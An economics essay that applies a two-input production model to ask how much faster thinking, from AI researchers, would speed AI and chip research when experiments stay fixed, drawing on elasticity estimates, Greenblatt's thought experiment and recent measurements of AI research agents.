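*Y* is the rate of research progress, *L* is thinking and *K* is experiments. All three equal 1 at NormalCorp. The elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ), measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of the other. The inputs are complements, like land and water, when the elasticity is below 1, and substitutes when it is above 1. When it is exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of *L* × *K*.

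The table keeps experiments fixed and changes only thinking, by a factor of 50.

| Elasticity of substitution | Gain from thinking 50 times as fast | Loss from thinking 50 times as slowly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no substitution) | none | 50-fold |
| 0.5 | 2-fold | 25-fold |
| 1 | 7-fold | 7-fold |
| 2 | 16-fold | 3-fold |

In every row, the gain multiplied by the loss is about 50. This follows from the formula, because the two inputs have equal weights and doubling both doubles the output. The more a company loses from slower thinking, the less it gains from faster thinking, which is the reverse of what Greenblatt's argument suggests. The gain and the loss are equal only at an elasticity of 1.

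His numbers fit together. Headcount adds a factor of about three to the 50-fold difference between the companies, so the gain and the loss should multiply to about 150. A tenfold loss then implies a 15-fold gain, which is close to his guess of 20. But this works because his estimate of the loss already implies an elasticity slightly above 1. A sceptic who thinks SlowCorp would do 75 times worse than NormalCorp can consistently expect AutomatedCorp to go only twice as fast. The thought experiment makes the disagreement precise but doesn't settle it, because the two sides expect different results from SlowCorp.

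The gain also depends on the weight given to thinking. If the elasticity is 1, thinking 50 times as fast gives a 15-fold gain with a weight of 0.7, but only a 3.2-fold gain with a weight of 0.3. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses an elasticity of 1 and a weight of 0.7 for research in general, and takes the weight from the share of American research spending that goes to labour.

Spending also provides some of the evidence Greenblatt asks for. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, when a company spends its research budget efficiently, an input's share of the budget equals its weight. At an elasticity of 0.5, the aliens' thinking would have a weight of 98%, so they would spend almost everything on researchers. Human AI companies spend a much smaller share. One estimate cited in the same paper puts researchers' salaries at about a third of the cost of developing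 a model, so by this measure we are not like the slow aliens. Greenblatt's partial answer is that companies can pay for more researchers but not for faster ones, so their budgets don't measure what extra speed would be worth.

### Estimates for AI research

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity from the budgets of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper over that time while wages rose. If the two inputs are good substitutes, companies should have responded by buying far more computing power per employee. The equation is

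ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/r) + constant,

where *K* is research computing, *H* is the number of staff, *w* is the wage, *r* is the price of computing and σ is the elasticity.

The basic version of the estimate gives an elasticity of 2.58. By the formula above, research would go 19 times as fast if thinking went 50 times as fast. A second version counts experiments by the number of training runs a company could afford at the size of its largest models. These runs became more expensive as the models grew, and companies kept paying for them. This version gives −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically no different from zero. An elasticity of zero means that faster thinking alone would bring no gain.

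The choice matters a lot because an elasticity below 1 limits how much extra thinking can raise research effort. At an elasticity of 0.5, the limit is a factor of two. With any elasticity below 1, automated researchers could cause an explosion without more computing power only if human researchers could have caused one by themselves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. Above 1 there is no limit, and the outcome depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find.

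The data are thin, with only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. The staff figures include people who do no research, and some wages come from job advertisements. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training its models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. An error in the assumed ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did.

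Whitfill and Wu report that their robustness checks gave qualitatively similar results. But when they calculated the price of computing differently, the basic estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which makes the inputs weak complements. Using only data from 2020 onwards gave an estimate of 1.49, with a wide margin of error. The estimate based on frontier-sized experiments stayed near or below zero in every check.

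Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, assume an elasticity of 1 and give computing power a weight of about two-thirds. These assumptions cut the returns to research labour about threefold, which puts them below the level needed for an explosion. With the same values, researchers who thought 50 times as fast would make research 3.7 times as fast.

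Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI as saying that it knows of no good estimate, and that complementary inputs are common elsewhere in the economy. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats research tasks as complements, but models only how AI thinking replaces human thinking. It leaves experimental computing, which might be a strong complement to labour, for later work.

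*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive and lists ways to get better evidence. A company could give its teams random amounts of labour and computing power, which would be expensive. It could run the same experiment more cheaply with AI labour, or ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

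The survey might not help much, because no manager could guess precisely enough to distinguish between the elasticities. In the formula with equal weights, doubling the researchers makes progress 1.33 times as fast at an elasticity of 0.5, 1.41 times at 1 and 1.46 times at 2. A tenfold increase separates the cases much better, at 1.8, 3.2 and 4.3 times. We can learn little from the historical record partly because nobody has yet given a company far more thinking while keeping its experiments the same.

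### What limits AI-assisted research now?

AI companies are beginning to do this to themselves. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* measures use by what OpenAI's researchers would pay for their AI agents at list prices. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, the agents already supply 3.1 workdays of effort for each eight hours of human work. If an agent's workday were worth a person's, OpenAI would have about four times as much thinking. With the same experiments, and equal weights on thinking and experiments, research would then go 1.6 times as fast if the elasticity were 0.5 and 2.3 times as fast if it were 2.

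An agent's workday is not yet worth a person's. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how much agents speed up its research and where they fall short. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents completed 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. People still do the parts that agents can't, so human thinking limits the pace of research, as in the chip-design example where AI does 60% of the work instantly.

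*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates that for AI progress to accelerate without more people or computing power, each one-point rise in Epoch AI's index of model ability would have to make AI research roughly 15% more productive. Anthropic's engineers reported that its AI made them four times as productive after a rise of 16 points. That works out at 9% per point, which is probably an overestimate. But the effect per point has been growing, so the 15% threshold may not be far away.

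Help Net Security lists computing power as a potential constraint on OpenAI's progress, along with tasks that are hard to automate. Those tasks could hold research back as they take up more of the researchers' time.

Thinking can make up for a shortage of computing power mainly by improving the choice of experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI makes those choices. On eight open-ended AI research problems, a model designed experiments and interpreted the results while a separate coding agent ran them. Each attempt could use at most 40 hours of one H100's time, or 120 hours by the clock. To reach the same score, the best human expert attempt on each problem needed 2.3 times as much computing as Claude Opus 5.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

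In the formula, this is equivalent to running more than twice as many experiments with the same computing power. The advantage has doubled about every three months since December 2025. But the models' final scores have kept doubling about every 14.6 months, so the improvement may be mostly in how soon a model reaches a good result.

AI does worse when it also has to choose the problem, although such choices are hard to score. Anthropic built a test from experienced AI safety researchers' preferences between pairs of research proposals, and estimated that human researchers agree with those preferences only 77% of the time. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the scientific literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell far behind in concrete approaches.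 Publications are an imperfect standard, because a good idea that nobody pursued would count as a miss. Still, the comparison suggests that AI is better at working through a problem efficiently than at choosing one.

### Three chipmakers with the same wafers

The three companies can also be chipmakers with the same test wafers. Greenblatt's timing doesn't work for them, because fifty times as many machines would not cut the time to process a batch of wafers from seven weeks to one day. SlowCorp would have no finished wafers by the end of its week. A fairer comparison would give every company the same calendar year and factory, and change only how fast the engineers think.

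Suppose again that a learning cycle consists of twenty days of thinking and forty days of making and measuring wafers. NormalCorp completes six cycles in the year. AutomatedCorp's engineers finish their thinking in under half a day, so the company completes nine. SlowCorp's engineers need a thousand days to think, so the company gets about a third of the way through one cycle. Slowing the engineers divides the number of cycles by about 17, while speeding them up multiplies it by 1.5.

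These results fit the two-input formula. Amdahl's law is that formula with an elasticity of 0.5 and each input's share of the time as its weight. People who think of chip development as a fixed sequence of thinking and waiting are therefore assuming a low elasticity. They should expect SlowCorp to fail badly and AutomatedCorp to gain little, and Greenblatt's argument gives them no reason to change their minds.

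Better choices of experiment could raise the elasticity for chips, as they do for AI. If AutomatedCorp's engineers were also 2.3 times as efficient with their experiments, they could finish a generation in about three cycles instead of six. That would take them about 120 days, compared with 360 at NormalCorp, so they would go three times as fast, while speed alone would make them only 1.5 times as fast.

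However, the 2.3 comes from AI problems, which are much easier to experiment on than wafers. An AI experiment often runs in hours and ends with a score, and researchers can try an idea on a small model first. Chip engineers can test some steps in short loops, but some faults, such as those in spin-on insulators, appear only in high-volume production. The reader's argument that only experiments near the final scale count may be partly wrong for AI, but it applies well to a new manufacturing process.

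AI companies can also switch computers between running AI researchers and running experiments. Greenblatt assumes that AutomatedCorp uses a fifth of its computing power to run its researchers, and it could change that share if it had too many ideas or too few. A chipmaker with too many ideas can't make the same switch, because engineers can't do the work of lithography machines. The world's AI computing capacity has also been growing about 3.3-fold a year, by an estimate cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. AI researchers will therefore be able to run more experiments each year, even if thinking can't replace experiments, but no similar growth in development wafers is in sight.

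One reader of *Slow corporations* could not ignore the things that take a fixed time, such as deliveries of physical parts. Greenblatt replied that these delays matter little to AI progress over a year. He is probably right about AI, but they take up much of the schedule in chip manufacturing.

Circuit design is closer to AI research than to manufacturing because its experiments are mostly simulations, and designers can run more of them with more computers. The estimates for AI research are therefore a reasonable guide to circuit design, but not to shrinking transistors, which still requires experiments on wafers.

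Even for wafers, the 1.5-fold gain applies to a factory built around engineers of ordinary speed. The objection that research methods suit the present balance of inputs applies here too, but this time it favours the fast engineers. SlowCorp would not pay for night shifts or urgent batches, because its wafers would sit for years before anyone studied them. AutomatedCorp would keep spare machines idle so that its test wafers never had to queue. If that cut the forty days to twenty, its engineers would go three times as fast as NormalCorp's without choosing any better experiments. But they would first have to wait two or three years for the factory to be built.
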